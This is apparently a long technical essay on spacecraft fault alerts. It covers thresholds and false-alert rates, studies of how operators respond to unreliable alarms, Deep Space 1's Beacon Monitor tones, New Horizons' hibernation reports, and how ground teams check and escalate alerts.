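If the team cannot act in time, even a correct alert prevents no damage, so the threshold rises to 100 percent. For example, when a fault does its damage in five hours and the response takes 228 hours, an alert has little value as a request for help. The team may still want a report to learn what happened.

The rule also needs well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 20 percent of the events the software gives a 20 percent probability turn out to be real. Many detectors produce only a score for how unusual the data look. Others are trained on data in which faults are far more common than in flight. Suppose a reading is 99 times as likely during a fault as in normal operation. If half the training examples were faults, the software would give a 99 percent probability that the reading came from a fault. If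 only one reading in 1,000 comes from a fault in flight, the correct probability is about 9 percent.

Checking the software's calibration near a 1 percent threshold takes many cases. Even if the software is perfectly calibrated and gives each of 300 independent events a 1 percent chance of being real, there is a 5 percent chance that none of them are. A mission with one fault a month would need to investigate alerts for years to detect a moderate calibration error.

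A team that cannot agree on how to weigh missed anomalies against false alerts can start with the number of alerts it has time to investigate. If the threshold allowed two false alerts a week, or about 8.6 in 30 days, and recall stayed at 95 percent, the 76-channel detector would have a precision of 10 percent. The team would then need to test how much a threshold that strict lowers recall.

### Ways to reduce false alerts

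Designers can also reduce false alerts by changing what happens between a detection and a message.

| Method | Possible delay | Possible misses | Effect of correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require several detections in a row | The time for the extra readings | Brief or intermittent events | Weakens the method |
| Require several sensors to agree | The time until the slowest sensor responds | Events that only one sensor detects | Weakens the method |
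| Group related detections | The time the software waits for more detections | A second fault inside the group | Makes grouping more useful |
| Use several urgency levels | The time that low-urgency messages wait | Real events that people ignore at a low level | Can put many false alerts in the top level at once |

How much a persistence requirement reduces false alerts depends on whether errors are independent. Requiring the 76-channel software to make two detections in a row on the same channel would delay correct alerts by only one second. If errors were independent, the software would then raise a false alert about once in 400 years. But a disturbance that corrupts one reading often corrupts the next. If each false detection had a 10 percent chance of being followed by another, two in a row would occur about 20 times in 30 days, and precision would be roughly 5 percent.

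Requiring several abnormal readings in a row mostly delays the alert for a lasting fault, which has many chances to meet the requirement. The rule can miss a short event, which may have only one chance. If the software detects each abnormal reading with a probability of 95 percent, a rule that requires three in a row will catch an event lasting exactly three readings 86 percent of the time. The method doesn't work for a neutrino, which passes through the detector only once.

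Combining sensors has a similar weakness. Suppose that each of the 76 channels has two sensors and that both must indicate a fault to trigger an alert. If their errors were independent, both would give false detections at the same time once in a trillion samples. If 1 percent of each sensor's false detections came from a cause that affected both, such as a voltage drop in their shared power supply, the rate would be 10,000 times higher. That would produce about two false alerts in 30 days, compared with 197 for one sensor per channel and almost none for two sensors with independent errors.

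If two sensors each independently detect 95 percent of faults and both must agree, recall falls to 90 percent. If there are three such sensors and any two must agree, recall rises to 99 percent. The third sensor also lets the system keep working if one fails, but it adds mass and wiring and uses more power.

Grouping leaves the detector unchanged but combines detections that are close in time or come from related equipment. If the 197 false alerts arrived in bursts of about ten, the operator would receive some 20 messages. People may not use all the separate messages anyway. Stanton, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, describes a 1972 study in which a skilled operator facing seven simultaneous alarms apparently never used more than four, and often only one. The main risk is that a new fault starts during a burst from an old one and may be missed because its detections are added to the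 same group. Software can send the first detection at once and add the others later, which avoids delaying the alert while the group is collected but gives the operator an incomplete first message.

Urgency levels replace one threshold with several. For the fuel valve, software might store events below 1 percent, list those between 1 and 20 percent for the next routine contact, and request immediate help above 20 percent. Deep Space 1 had four such levels for requesting contact. Evidence of a real leak can be weak at first, so the software needs to raise the level as the evidence grows. Urgency should also reflect the time until harm, since a 5 percent chance of losing the spacecraft tonight may deserve attention before a 90 percent chance of slow wear.

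### How people respond to false alerts and misses

The cost rule treats the operator's response as fixed, but people change how they respond as they learn how often a system is wrong. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding mental and manual control task and interrupted it with alarms. Either 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true, and their colours and sounds signalled three levels of urgency. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the proportion of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10 percent responded to all of the alarms or none.

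Matching, or responding to the same percentage of alarms as are true, is a poor strategy if the alarms look alike and nobody can check them. If 75 percent of alarms are true, a person who always responds is right 75 percent of the time, while a person who responds to a random 75 percent of them is right only 62.5 percent of the time. Matching also lowers the recall of the whole system. If a detector finds 95 percent of faults but an operator responds to a random quarter of its alerts, only 24 percent of faults get a response.

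People are less likely to ignore alerts when they can check them. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes four experiments, published by Manzey and colleagues in 2014, in which participants supervised a simulated chemical plant while doing a second task. The alerts' precision ranged from 10 to 90 percent. When precision was low and participants had no way to check the alerts, they ignored many of them. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. A heavier workload on the second task made them ignore alerts again.

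Schuler also combined results from 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once. For each 10-percentage-point rise in precision, the share of alerts people acted on without checking rose by about 7 percentage points, and the share they checked fell by about 5. Above a precision of about 70 percent, people acted without checking more often than they checked. That threshold is uncertain because the figures for checking alerts came from only three publications.

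False alerts and misses can affect people in different ways. Researchers use "compliance" for acting when an alert sounds and "reliance" for leaving the equipment alone while the system is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether false alerts reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance, using 32 students in four groups. They described the experiment in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a report that preceded their 2007 journal article.

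Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target in position while watching a gauge that was hard to read. After practice there were 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which included a fault. One group had no automated aid, and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60 percent of trials, but one aid's errors were all false alerts and the other's were all misses. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

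| Aid | Correct alerts | False alerts | Misses | Average response time | Response time after a correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Only false alerts | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Only misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

Students whose aid gave false alerts took about four times as long to respond to a correct alert as those with a perfect aid, which suggests that they were checking the gauge first. Even so, they accepted 35 percent of the false alerts. They also kept watching the gauge when the aid was silent, although it never missed a fault, and their joystick control suffered. False alerts therefore reduced both compliance and reliance. Students whose aid missed faults relied on it less but still responded quickly to its alerts.

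Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alerts do more damage overall than misses, but the difference in joystick control between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant. The students in the experiment could also always see the gauge, and they caught 95 percent of the faults that the aid missed. A spacecraft's operator often cannot see the readings when no alert arrives, so a miss can do much more harm than it did in the laboratory.

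### When does an imperfect aid stop helping?

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon combined earlier studies to estimate how reliable an aid must be to improve on people working alone. An aid's reliability is the share of all cases, with or without a fault, that it judges correctly. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues describe the method in *Separation Management*, a 2012 technical note from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons from −2 to 2, according to whether people did significantly worse or better with the aid, and fitted a line relating the scores to reliability. The line crossed zero at 70 percent reliability, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77 percent.

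Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their line crossed zero at 65 percent, but the interval ran from 39 to 72 percent. All the results in which an aid made performance worse came from two studies by the same research group, and without them there would have been no crossing point to estimate.

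They also found no reliable relationship between an aid's precision and how much it helped. In one visual search experiment, an aid with a precision of only 23 percent helped people substantially. The participants had no other task to do, so looking at a wrong location may have done little harm.

The 70 percent figure would be a poor target for a spacecraft. Reliability includes cases where the system correctly raises no alert, and these are nearly all cases when faults are rare. Software that never raised an alert would therefore pass a 70 percent test. The 76-channel detector would also pass easily because it classifies almost every sample correctly, although only 0.5 percent of its alerts are real.

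Other studies found that false alerts did little harm, or less harm than misses. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data around 497 real-world alerts, 47 percent of which were false. At facilities with higher rates of false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, so they evidently had other information about the aircraft. This is good evidence that experts can tolerate frequent false alerts when they follow the situation directly, but it may not apply to a team that depends on an alert to learn of a problem.

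According to Schuler's review, student pilots in a 2007 experiment by Wickens and Colcombe did better with an aid that made four false alerts for each miss than with one that made equal numbers of both. In a study by Gérard and Manzey (2010), people reacted more strongly to misses than to false alerts. When the share of alerts that were correct fell from 90 to 70 percent, people acted on them without checking about 25 percent less. A drop from 98 to 93 percent in the share of silences that were correct had a similar effect on people's willingness to trust silences without checking.

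### Alerts that state a likelihood

An alert can include the probability that it is real, as a number or as one of a few levels. In principle this helps people avoid random matching, because they can respond to the alerts that are likely to be real and check or postpone the others, but experimental results are mixed.

*Do We Really Need More Stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) compared four alert systems used by participants who were also doing a second task. Two systems gave only on-or-off alerts, one with a low threshold and one with a high threshold, and the other two expressed likelihood in three or four stages. Only the four-stage and high-threshold systems helped people and software together distinguish real events from false ones better than the low-threshold system did. The high-threshold system missed more events by itself, but people and software together missed the fewest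 events when using it. Fewer false alerts may therefore improve people's responses enough to compensate for a detector's extra misses, at least when people have another way to find the missed events.

An earlier experiment by Sorkin and colleagues (1988), which Schuler summarises, found that alerts with four levels of likelihood helped only when the participants' other task was difficult. Only six students took part, though they completed about 8,000 trials. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that people made inefficient use of an aid that gave a yes-or-no judgement with an estimate of its certainty. Although the aid was quite accurate, they did considerably worse than pairs of people working together. An operator who is shown a probability may therefore not give it the right weight.

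### From laboratory tasks to rare space alerts

Schuler notes that experimenters usually make dangerous events more common than they are in real life. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, faults occurred once a minute on average. A rate of one fault in 30 days is about 43,000 times lower. Long quiet periods also make it harder for people to stay attentive, and an experiment lasting less than an hour can hardly measure this effect.

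After each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show the students whether they had been right. A space operator may wait weeks to find out, or never find out, which makes it harder to learn how much to trust an alert. If a system's precision is 20 percent, ten alerts in a row have an 11 percent chance of all being false, and such a run may lead an operator to underestimate the system.

Checking an alert also takes a spacecraft team far longer, perhaps another contact and several hours of work, whereas the students could look at a gauge in a second or two. But the team may have days to discuss a slow fault, and its members know their equipment far better than students know an invented gauge. These differences could make the effect of false alerts either larger or smaller than in the experiments. A couple of false alerts could discourage the engineers in the SMAP pilot, whereas each student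 in the false-alert group had 32 in 40 minutes.

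## What to send to Earth

Checking an alert can take hours of work and another contact with the spacecraft, so the first message should include enough information for the operator to begin checking. Longer messages need more antenna time or a stronger signal, so designers have to decide how much the spacecraft sends at first and how much it keeps until someone asks for it.

### From a tone to full telemetry

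A spacecraft can send a status tone, a short summary, selected evidence or full telemetry. The table compares these options for an invented probe that has 1,000 telemetry channels, records two bytes per second from each and transmits 100 bits per second.

| Message | Contents | Time needed | What an operator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status tone | One of four urgency levels | Up to 15 minutes of listening | How soon the probe needs contact |
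| Short summary | 115 bytes about one event | 9 seconds | Which part is affected, when and how badly |
| Selected evidence | 10 minutes of readings from 10 channels | 16 minutes | Whether the readings support the summary |
| Full telemetry | One day of readings from every channel | 160 days | Whether anything else went wrong, including faults the software missed |

A tone can take longer to detect than the summary takes to send, but it works with a much weaker signal, so a smaller antenna can receive it. This probe cannot send full telemetry, and real missions face similar limits. DeCoste, Finley and colleagues wrote in *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment* that planned missions to Europa and Pluto would return only about 5 percent of their engineering data.

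Selected evidence is useful only if the software chooses the right channels. If it reports an overheating battery and sends data from ten battery channels, an operator may not see that the real fault is in a power supply that also feeds the battery's thermometer.

Some diagnoses need far more data than a summary can hold. In November 1999 the star tracker on Deep Space 1, a NASA technology probe, stopped working, and the spacecraft could no longer determine its full orientation. *The Deep Space 1 Extended Mission* (Rayman and Varghese, 2001) reports that engineers needed a large volume of telemetry to understand the tracker's behaviour, but a slow link and infrequent contacts severely hampered their first analysis. They could investigate properly only after January 2000, when they found a way to point the main antenna at Earth. They then confirmed that the failure was permanent, but never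 established its mechanism.

### The contents of an alert

The table shows what a useful alert might contain, using an invented battery fault on a probe nine light-hours from Earth.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | Battery 2 is hotter than expected |
| Time | Began 3 May, 03:10; clock accurate to 1 second |
| Urgency | Contact needed within two days |
| Confidence | 80 percent probability of a real fault |
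| Evidence | 31 °C against a predicted 24 °C for 40 minutes; neighbouring thermometers normal |
| Action already taken | Switched off heater B at 03:50; reversible |
| Deadline for a reply | A command must leave Earth by 8 May, 18:00 |
| Not sent | Full-rate readings from 12 power channels, stored until 12 May |

The command has to reach the probe by 03:00 on 9 May, so the deadline for sending it allows for the signal's travel time. If the deadline gave only the arrival time, a tired team could send the command nine hours too late. The team also needs to know how accurate the probe's clock is to match the event with other records. In tests on Deep Space 1, the conversion from the spacecraft's clock to Earth time was wrong by 18 or 19 seconds.

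Listing the action already taken lets the team avoid sending a conflicting command. In the example, a drop in temperature after 03:50 might also mean the heater was the cause.

Designers can easily forget to make an alert list the data the spacecraft did not send. Without that list, an operator who sees no power readings cannot tell whether they were normal or the software left them out. If the list also includes the date until which the spacecraft will store the unsent data, the team knows how long it has to request the data before newer data replace them.

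### Deep Space 1's four tones

Deep Space 1, launched in October 1998, carried 12 new technologies to test in flight. One of them, the Beacon Monitor Experiment, combined a status tone with an onboard summary. The spacecraft would assess its own health and send a tone, and people would schedule a full contact only if the tone showed that one was needed. The meanings and examples below come from DeCoste and colleagues, and the illustrative contact times come from JPL's *Beacon Monitor Operations*.

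| Tone | Meaning | Example | Contact needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Everything is working as expected | – | None |
| Interesting | An unusual event occurred but is not urgent | A device reset to clear a radiation-induced error | Within a month |
| Important | The spacecraft could deteriorate or lose data | Memory is nearly full | Within a week |
| Urgent | A critical part has failed and the spacecraft cannot recover by itself | The ion engine's steering mechanism is stuck | Immediately |

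If no tone arrived, the beacon system might be off, the antenna might not be pointing at Earth, or a fault might have prevented transmission. The problem could also be at the ground station, as in a March 1999 test when high winds and computer trouble interrupted reception.

DeCoste and colleagues treat the tone as a request for help, which needs to carry only enough information for people to decide when to respond. They warn against thinking of it as a small piece of telemetry, because that makes it easy to argue for adding a little more.

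A mission can change which events produce each tone. In *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations of the DS1 Beacon Monitor*, Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues give the example of a device reset. Early in a mission, a reset might be urgent because nobody expected it or fully understands its consequences. Later, when the team knows the spacecraft better, it might only be interesting. Operators therefore need to know which rules the spacecraft was using when it selected the tone.

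Tones were especially useful for a spacecraft with an ion engine, which thrusts gently for months. Deep Space 1 would miss its target asteroid if it lost more than a few weeks of thrust, and if a fault stopped the engine just after a weekly contact, the team might not find out for a week. A tone between contacts could shorten that delay to a few days.

### How the ground detected a tone

For the beacon, Deep Space 1 suppressed its radio's carrier signal and sent a pair of tones, one above the carrier frequency and one below it. Each tone was 20 kilohertz from the carrier frequency for nominal, 25 for interesting, 30 for important and 35 for urgent. If the transmitter's frequency drifted, both tones moved together and the spacing between them stayed the same.

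The detector on the ground worked in four steps:

1. It divided the recorded signal into short stretches and calculated the strength of each frequency in every stretch.
2. It corrected for the drift and added the stretches together, so that a steady tone stood out from the changing noise.
3. It measured the energy in pairs of tones at each of the four spacings.
4. It compared the strongest result with a threshold and reported either that message or no signal.

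The detector was meant to find, after listening for 1,000 seconds, a signal whose total power equalled the noise power in a band one hertz wide. Before launch, it found simulated signals five times as strong in 10 seconds, with a 1 percent probability of a false detection.

In flight, the transmitter's frequency was much less predictable than the team had expected, and engineers had to shift the receiver by hand to keep the signal in the recorded band. Turning the spacecraft to photograph asteroids for navigation also changed the temperature of the oscillator that set the frequency. The frequency could then drift by more than 6 hertz per second, too fast for the detector to follow if the signal was weak. The recommended solution was to wait about four hours after such a turn before sending a tone, but an urgent tone sent during that time would have been harder to detect.

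### What the onboard summary contained

If a tone called for contact, the spacecraft would send its summary in order of priority. Everything important was meant to fit into one session of four to eight hours.

1. An overview of events since the last contact, such as limit violations and changes of operating mode.
2. Detailed readings around each violation, from the sensor that crossed its limit and from related sensors.
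3. Occasional readings from all sensors, for example every 15 minutes, to fill the gaps.
4. Data that engineers had requested in advance, for example about a manoeuvre.

If the contact ended early, the operator would lose the least important data. The software also kept separate limits for activities such as cruising, thrusting and manoeuvring.

The detailed readings turned out to be too sparse. For each violation, the software stored ten samples two minutes apart, which covered about 20 minutes but could miss a brief change between samples. The team had chosen the long interval so that repeated violations on one channel would not fill the memory reserved for telemetry. For the extended mission, the team planned to store 20 samples six seconds apart, which would show far more detail but cover only about two minutes. It also planned to cap the number of violations recorded per channel.

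### Success criteria and test results

The Beacon Monitor team agreed measurable targets with the Deep Space 1 project before the experiment.

| Task | Target |
|---|---|
| Choose the right tone for an urgent condition | 95% |
| Detect the tone on Earth | 95% |
| Deliver the message | Within 1 hour |
| Capture a major event in the summary | 90% with ordinary limits, 70% with adaptive limits |
| Provide enough data to decide on corrective action | 75% |
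| Reduce the cost of routine operations | 25% |

The tasks form a chain, so the overall success rate is lower than the target for any single task. If a system only just met the targets with ordinary limits, and failures at each step were independent, the whole chain would succeed for 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 61 percent of urgent events. With adaptive limits, it would succeed for 47 percent. In some of the remaining cases, the team could recover by requesting more data, which would require another exchange.

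The team held 12 test sessions between January and April 1999, and most of them succeeded. In three tests in April, the onboard software selected the tone, and the engineer operating the detector did not know which tone to expect. The detector identified the tone each time, but it was always the "interesting" one. The team would have needed 59 independent detections in a row to be 95 percent confident that the detection rate was at least 95 percent.

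The team declared the technology fully validated in July 1999. The tests showed that the parts worked together, but the mission did not rely on the system during its prime phase, which ended that September. Engineers did not use the summaries to determine the spacecraft's condition, and the team could not calculate actual cost savings.

The most important alert, the urgent tone, was also never tested in real use. Deep Space 1 was supposed to send it when entering standby mode, which was for faults that its fault protection could not correct. In an early account, Sherwood and colleagues described this link as part of the system. DeCoste and colleagues later reported that the software was on board but never enabled. The team sent and detected the urgent tone on command, but no fault ever triggered it.

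### False alerts in flight

Most of the known false alerts came from the onboard summary, which opened a record whenever a reading crossed a limit. The team first switched it on in February 1999, with limits just outside the range of values seen since launch. Several channels crossed their limits almost immediately because many limits were in engineering units such as degrees, while the software stored much of the data as raw sensor numbers. For example, a raw value of 150 would violate a limit of 40 °C even if it represented a temperature well below that.

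After correcting the units, the team tried again in March and found negative readings from sensors that could produce only values from 0 to 255. The flight software was treating these values as signed numbers, so it read 128 to 255 as −128 to −1. If both of a sensor's limits were 128 or higher, engineers could work around the error by subtracting 256 from each. But if a sensor's normal range ran from 100 to 150, healthy readings above 127 appeared as negative numbers and no pair of limits would work. A new software version in June avoided the problem.

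Ordinary cooling caused another set of false alerts. As Deep Space 1 moved away from the Sun, its temperature readings drifted below limits based on earlier, warmer data, and the team had to update the limits.

The software also sampled the sensors once a second, much more often than engineers had been receiving readings on the ground. If a spike lasts five seconds and the ground receives one reading a minute, engineers will see only about one spike in 12. The onboard software detected such brief changes and raised alerts. Separate records kept by fault protection confirmed that the readings were real, but the changes were harmless. Engineers had set the limits without knowing that these changes occurred.

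Planned turns caused false alerts too. When the spacecraft turned to photograph asteroids for navigation, its power and temperature readings left their normal cruising range, as engineers expected. The software had separate limits for manoeuvres, but it applied them only while the thrusters were firing to change the spacecraft's velocity. In September 1999 the team changed the software to apply them during navigation turns as well, and while the spacecraft settled afterwards.

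A more sophisticated detector would not have corrected the units, and it could have learned to treat the signed-number error as normal. The remaining problems came from not accounting for changing conditions. The software could apply different limits to different activities, but spacecraft engineers generally supplied one set of limits and asked the team to use it for every activity.

### Adaptive limits

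The experiment also tested ELMER, the neural network that adjusted the limits for 10 temperature sensors. The team trained it on the ground with the mission's first four months of data, then uploaded the results. Limited memory kept it from monitoring more sensors on board.

In ground tests with recorded data, ELMER tracked the slow drift of solar-array temperatures over 81 days much more closely than fixed limits did. It also detected a heater that switched on unexpectedly when the solar panels turned away from the Sun, even though nobody had written a rule for that event.

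ELMER's record in flight was less encouraging. There were only three violations of the adaptive limits during the prime mission. The team explained two as false alerts caused by navigation turns, and had not explained the third when it published its report. The precision was therefore either zero or one in three, depending on whether the third alert was a real fault. Three alerts are too few to show much about how ELMER would perform over a longer period, and the team did not measure how many faults it missed.

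### Antenna savings and the link to fault protection

DeCoste and colleagues estimated how much antenna time the tones could save in the extended mission over four weeks.

| | Without tones | With tones |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour telemetry sessions | 4 | 2 |
| Four-hour status checks | 4 | 0 |
| Half-hour tone sessions | 0 | 4 |
| Total antenna time | 48 hours | 18 hours |
| Estimated cost | $29,198 | $10,950 |

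Replacing the status checks would save 14 of the 30 hours. The other 16 depended on dropping every second telemetry session, and the project had not yet determined whether it could do that. The estimate also left out any extra contacts the tones might prompt. Two additional eight-hour sessions caused by false alerts would cancel more than half the saving.

To reduce false alerts, DeCoste and colleagues recommend fully integrating the alert software with fault protection. The two were closely connected on Deep Space 1 until a redesign about 18 months before launch separated them. The separation gave the beacon team more freedom to choose which sensors to monitor, but the team's software mostly checked single values against limits, whereas fault protection could combine several readings to identify a fault. Separate software can also record the wrong data, such as a temperature change while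 fault protection is responding to a failed power unit.

If an alert system uses the same tests as fault protection, it will miss any fault that fault protection misses. The recommendation does not address this drawback of joining the two systems. A mission can reduce the risk by using fault protection to choose the tone while still sending occasional readings from every sensor.

### What New Horizons' green reports prove

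New Horizons has used tones in routine operations for much longer than Deep Space 1 did. According to NASA (2025), it had hibernated 23 times since 2007. Stern (2017), in *No Sleeping Back on Earth!*, explains that hibernation turns off most systems but leaves the radios, main computer, power distribution and thermal control running. Once a week the spacecraft sends one of seven tones, from green (all is well) to several shades of red. In about 250 weeks of hibernation between 2007 and 2014, the team saw only a handful of red tones.

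The 321-day hibernation that ended in June 2026 was 48 days longer than the previous record, and NASA reported that every weekly tone was green. A choice among seven options carries at most 2.8 bits, so about 45 weekly reports carried at most about 126 bits in total, or 16 bytes.

When a green tone arrives, operators can conclude that the transmitter works, that the computer can run the program that selects the tone, and that this program found no problem among the conditions it checks. The spacecraft could still have a fault that the program doesn't check for, or slow wear that has not yet crossed a limit. The information also gets older between tones, and is more than a week old just before the next one arrives.

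Software can also assess its own condition incorrectly. After Deep Space 1 lost its star tracker, engineers reprogrammed it to navigate with its science camera. In July 2000, high solar activity filled the camera's pictures with false stars, and the software eventually locked on to the wrong star. It treated its orientation as correct until operators discovered the problem at the next scheduled contact. Until then, a tone based only on the software's assessment could have been green.

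Even a long run of green reports may not mean that the spacecraft has become more reliable. If "a handful" meant five red tones in 250 weeks, or one week in 50, and each week were independent, there would be a 40 percent chance of 45 green reports in a row with no improvement in reliability. A faulty program that always sent green would also produce this run. The red tones of earlier years are evidence that New Horizons can report trouble, although the team updated its fault protection software in 2025. After the probe woke, the team could check its condition better because they began downloading the health data that the green tones had summarised.

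### Why silence is ambiguous

Each weekly tone from New Horizons also shows that the spacecraft can still report. A system that transmits only when something is wrong does not provide this assurance. NASA considered such a system for SIRTF, the infrared telescope later named Spitzer. The telescope would normally contact Earth every 12 hours, and a ground antenna would listen every two hours for a distress signal. If the telescope had a problem, it would stop observing, turn towards Earth and transmit a plain carrier signal.

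The plan needed no change to the spacecraft and could cut the maximum wait before people learned of a fault from 12 hours to two. DeCoste and colleagues and Sherwood and colleagues both point out that if the antenna detected nothing, the telescope might be healthy or might have a fault that prevented it from transmitting. People would still have to wait for the 12-hour contact to learn of those faults.

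The following calculation shows the value of a regular "all well" signal. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a fault has already silenced a spacecraft, and that the ground misses a healthy spacecraft's signal 5 percent of the time. The table shows the probability of such a fault after several silent checks, assuming that misses are independent and no new faults occur.

| Silent checks in a row | If the spacecraft reports only trouble | If it sends a regular "all well" |
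|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 89% |

If the spacecraft reports only trouble, it is silent both when it is healthy and when it cannot transmit, so more silent checks don't help distinguish the two. With a regular signal, one missed report is usually a reception problem, but three in a row almost certainly mean something serious. The probability of a serious problem would rise more slowly with each missed report if the misses had a common cause, such as a storm at the ground station.

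Sherwood and colleagues point out that a missing tone does not necessarily mean that something is wrong, since an autonomous spacecraft may be doing a higher-priority task than reporting its health. This explanation becomes less plausible the longer the silence lasts. To interpret a missing tone, operators therefore need to know the history of the tones and when the last one arrived.

False detections matter more when people listen often. At the 1 percent rate from Deep Space 1's pre-launch test, a station that listened 12 times a day would detect a false call for help about every eight days. Sending a regular "all well" signal would have interrupted SIRTF's observations, because the spacecraft would have had to turn towards Earth each time. A mission can limit such interruptions by sending the signal only as often as its most urgent silent fault requires.

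### Compact alerts that explain themselves

Small satellites now have enough computing power to send a short explanation with an alert. *Embedded Spacecraft Fault Detection* (Phillips, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a prototype for Delfi Twin, a small-satellite mission that can send little data. The software predicts the temperatures of the battery, outer panels and onboard computer and compares them with the readings. It sends one packet when an abnormal event begins and another when the event ends.

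The packets average 114.4 bytes. They identify the affected part, when the event began, how long it has lasted and whether the part is hotter or cooler than expected. They also include the largest deviation, the detection rule that triggered the alert and, at the end of an event, why the software closed it. These details are stored as codes, which ground software can turn into a readable message. The packets do not include a cause, because a temperature difference alone cannot show whether a heater, a battery or a thermometer is at fault.

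Phillips also distinguishes missing data from a recovery. If telemetry stops during an event, the software records the loss of temperature data and closes the event without reporting a recovery. An operator can then tell a battery that cooled down from one that may have kept heating after the data stopped.

In a test with artificial faults, where the temperature predictions closely matched the simulated satellite, the prototype detected all 36 events that deserved an alert. When Phillips shifted all the temperatures by only 0.5 °C, the software produced about 93 false events a day, and its sensors were falsely in alert 76 percent of the time. At two packets per event, it would send about 21 kilobytes of misleading messages a day.

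Such a small error had a large effect because the detector adds up deviations over time. It divides each deviation by the normal variation, subtracts an allowance of 0.25 and adds the result to a running total. For the battery, the normal variation is about 0.18 °C, so a steady error of 0.5 °C adds roughly 2.5 with each reading. The total passes its limit of 4 on the second reading, within half a minute. This sensitivity helps the software find faults that develop slowly, but the software cannot distinguish them from a prediction that has become slightly wrong.

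Phillips then let the software gradually correct its predictions for each part. This cut false alerts to 0.02 percent of the time without losing any of the test events. But the software could also learn to treat a slow, real fault as normal, so Phillips recommends limiting the correction and showing its size to operators. A packet might then show that the battery is within 0.1 °C of its predicted temperature, but that the software has raised the prediction by 0.5 °C since March.

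The prototype ran on a development board, and the real satellite data used to examine it had no labels showing which events were faults. Phillips lists the operators' workflow among the things that still need validation, so whether these explanations help people reach the right decision still needs to be tested.

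## How ground teams receive and check an alert

The ground team has to respond to a spacecraft whose condition may have changed since it sent the alert. The table lists the steps in order for the invented battery fault from the last section. The probe is nine light-hours away, so the alert it sends at 04:00 on 3 May reaches Earth at 13:00.

| Step | Battery example |
|---|---|
| 1. Confirm receipt | The message is complete, and a person has read it |
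| 2. Name a responsible person | The on-call power engineer takes charge |
| 3. Establish the age of the data | The newest readings are nine hours old |
| 4. Reconstruct what the probe has done since | It was due to switch on its transmitter at 10:00, which warms the battery |
| 5. Seek independent evidence | Compare the battery's voltage with its temperature |
| 6. Choose a response | Wait, request the stored power readings or disconnect the battery |
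| 7. Check the command against the state expected on arrival | Will disconnecting the battery still be safe nine hours from now? |

Naming one person to handle the alert keeps others who saw it from assuming that someone else is doing so. For step 4, that person runs the stored schedule forward from the time of the alert and adds any commands already on their way. Without this step, the team might mistake ordinary warming from the transmitter for a worsening fault.

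Evidence is independent only if the cause of a false alert could not also have affected it. If a battery's thermometer triggers an alert, a second thermometer adds little if both report through the same faulty data unit, like the one that caused the space station's false ammonia alarm in 2015. The battery's voltage is better evidence if a separate circuit measures it.

The latest time to send a command is 18:00 on 8 May, 125 hours after the alert arrives, according to the alert. If each request for data takes 18 hours of signal travel and six hours of analysis, the team has time for five requests before it must act, provided antennas are free.

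### When nobody answers or no antenna is free

In 1996, a Stanford University team designed an early system for notifying operators. *A Beacon Monitoring System*, by Swartwout and Kitts, describes the plan for SAPPHIRE, a 16-kilogram satellite that would broadcast one of four status tones. Any tone except "normal" would trigger an alert to operators, for example by email, audible alarm or pager.

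A notification can go unanswered, so a team also needs an escalation rule. For example, the ground system might page the on-call engineer, then a deputy after 15 minutes and the mission manager after 30. If each has a 10 percent chance of not answering, independently of the others, all three will miss one alert in 1,000. But if the paging service also fails once in 100 alerts, about 1.1 percent of alerts will go unanswered. Adding a fourth person would barely change that figure, but telephoning the deputy through a different service would reduce it.

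An acknowledgement should stop the paging only when a named person accepts responsibility. The system can then start a second timer and call someone else if that person does not record a decision before it runs out.

The team may also need an antenna it has not booked. In the Stanford design, if the tone signalled a serious problem, the control centre would postpone SAPPHIRE's experiments, schedule ground stations for the satellite and rearrange other satellites' contacts. People did this scheduling by hand at first. A mission on the Deep Space Network cannot rearrange other missions' contacts itself. It can wait for its own next contact, ask another mission to give up time or, as Kepler's team did, declare a spacecraft emergency.

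The reply deadline helps the team decide whether to wait for its next booked contact or take antenna time from another mission. In the battery example, a contact already booked for 6 May would leave time to request data and still send a command by 8 May, so taking another mission's antenna would be hard to justify. The team must also book an antenna to receive the probe's response, which arrives eighteen hours after the command leaves. By then Earth has made three quarters of a turn, and the station that sent the command may be facing away from the probe.

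### Sorting alerts by urgency and cause

SAPPHIRE had two main operating modes, standard and safe, but its designers chose four tones because the ground team needed to respond in four ways.

| Tone | Cause | Response on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | All checks passed | Record the tone |
| Abnormal | A reading broke a limit | Notify the operator, who decides whether to schedule a contact |
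| Critical | Software entered safe mode, for example because of low battery voltage | Schedule ground stations and begin recovery |
| Emergency | The computer reset | Do the same, and restore the clock, settings and stored commands |

The last two tones both mean that the satellite is in safe mode. They differ because a computer reset erases information that operators must replace, while after a "critical" tone the experiment data may still be on board and worth saving.

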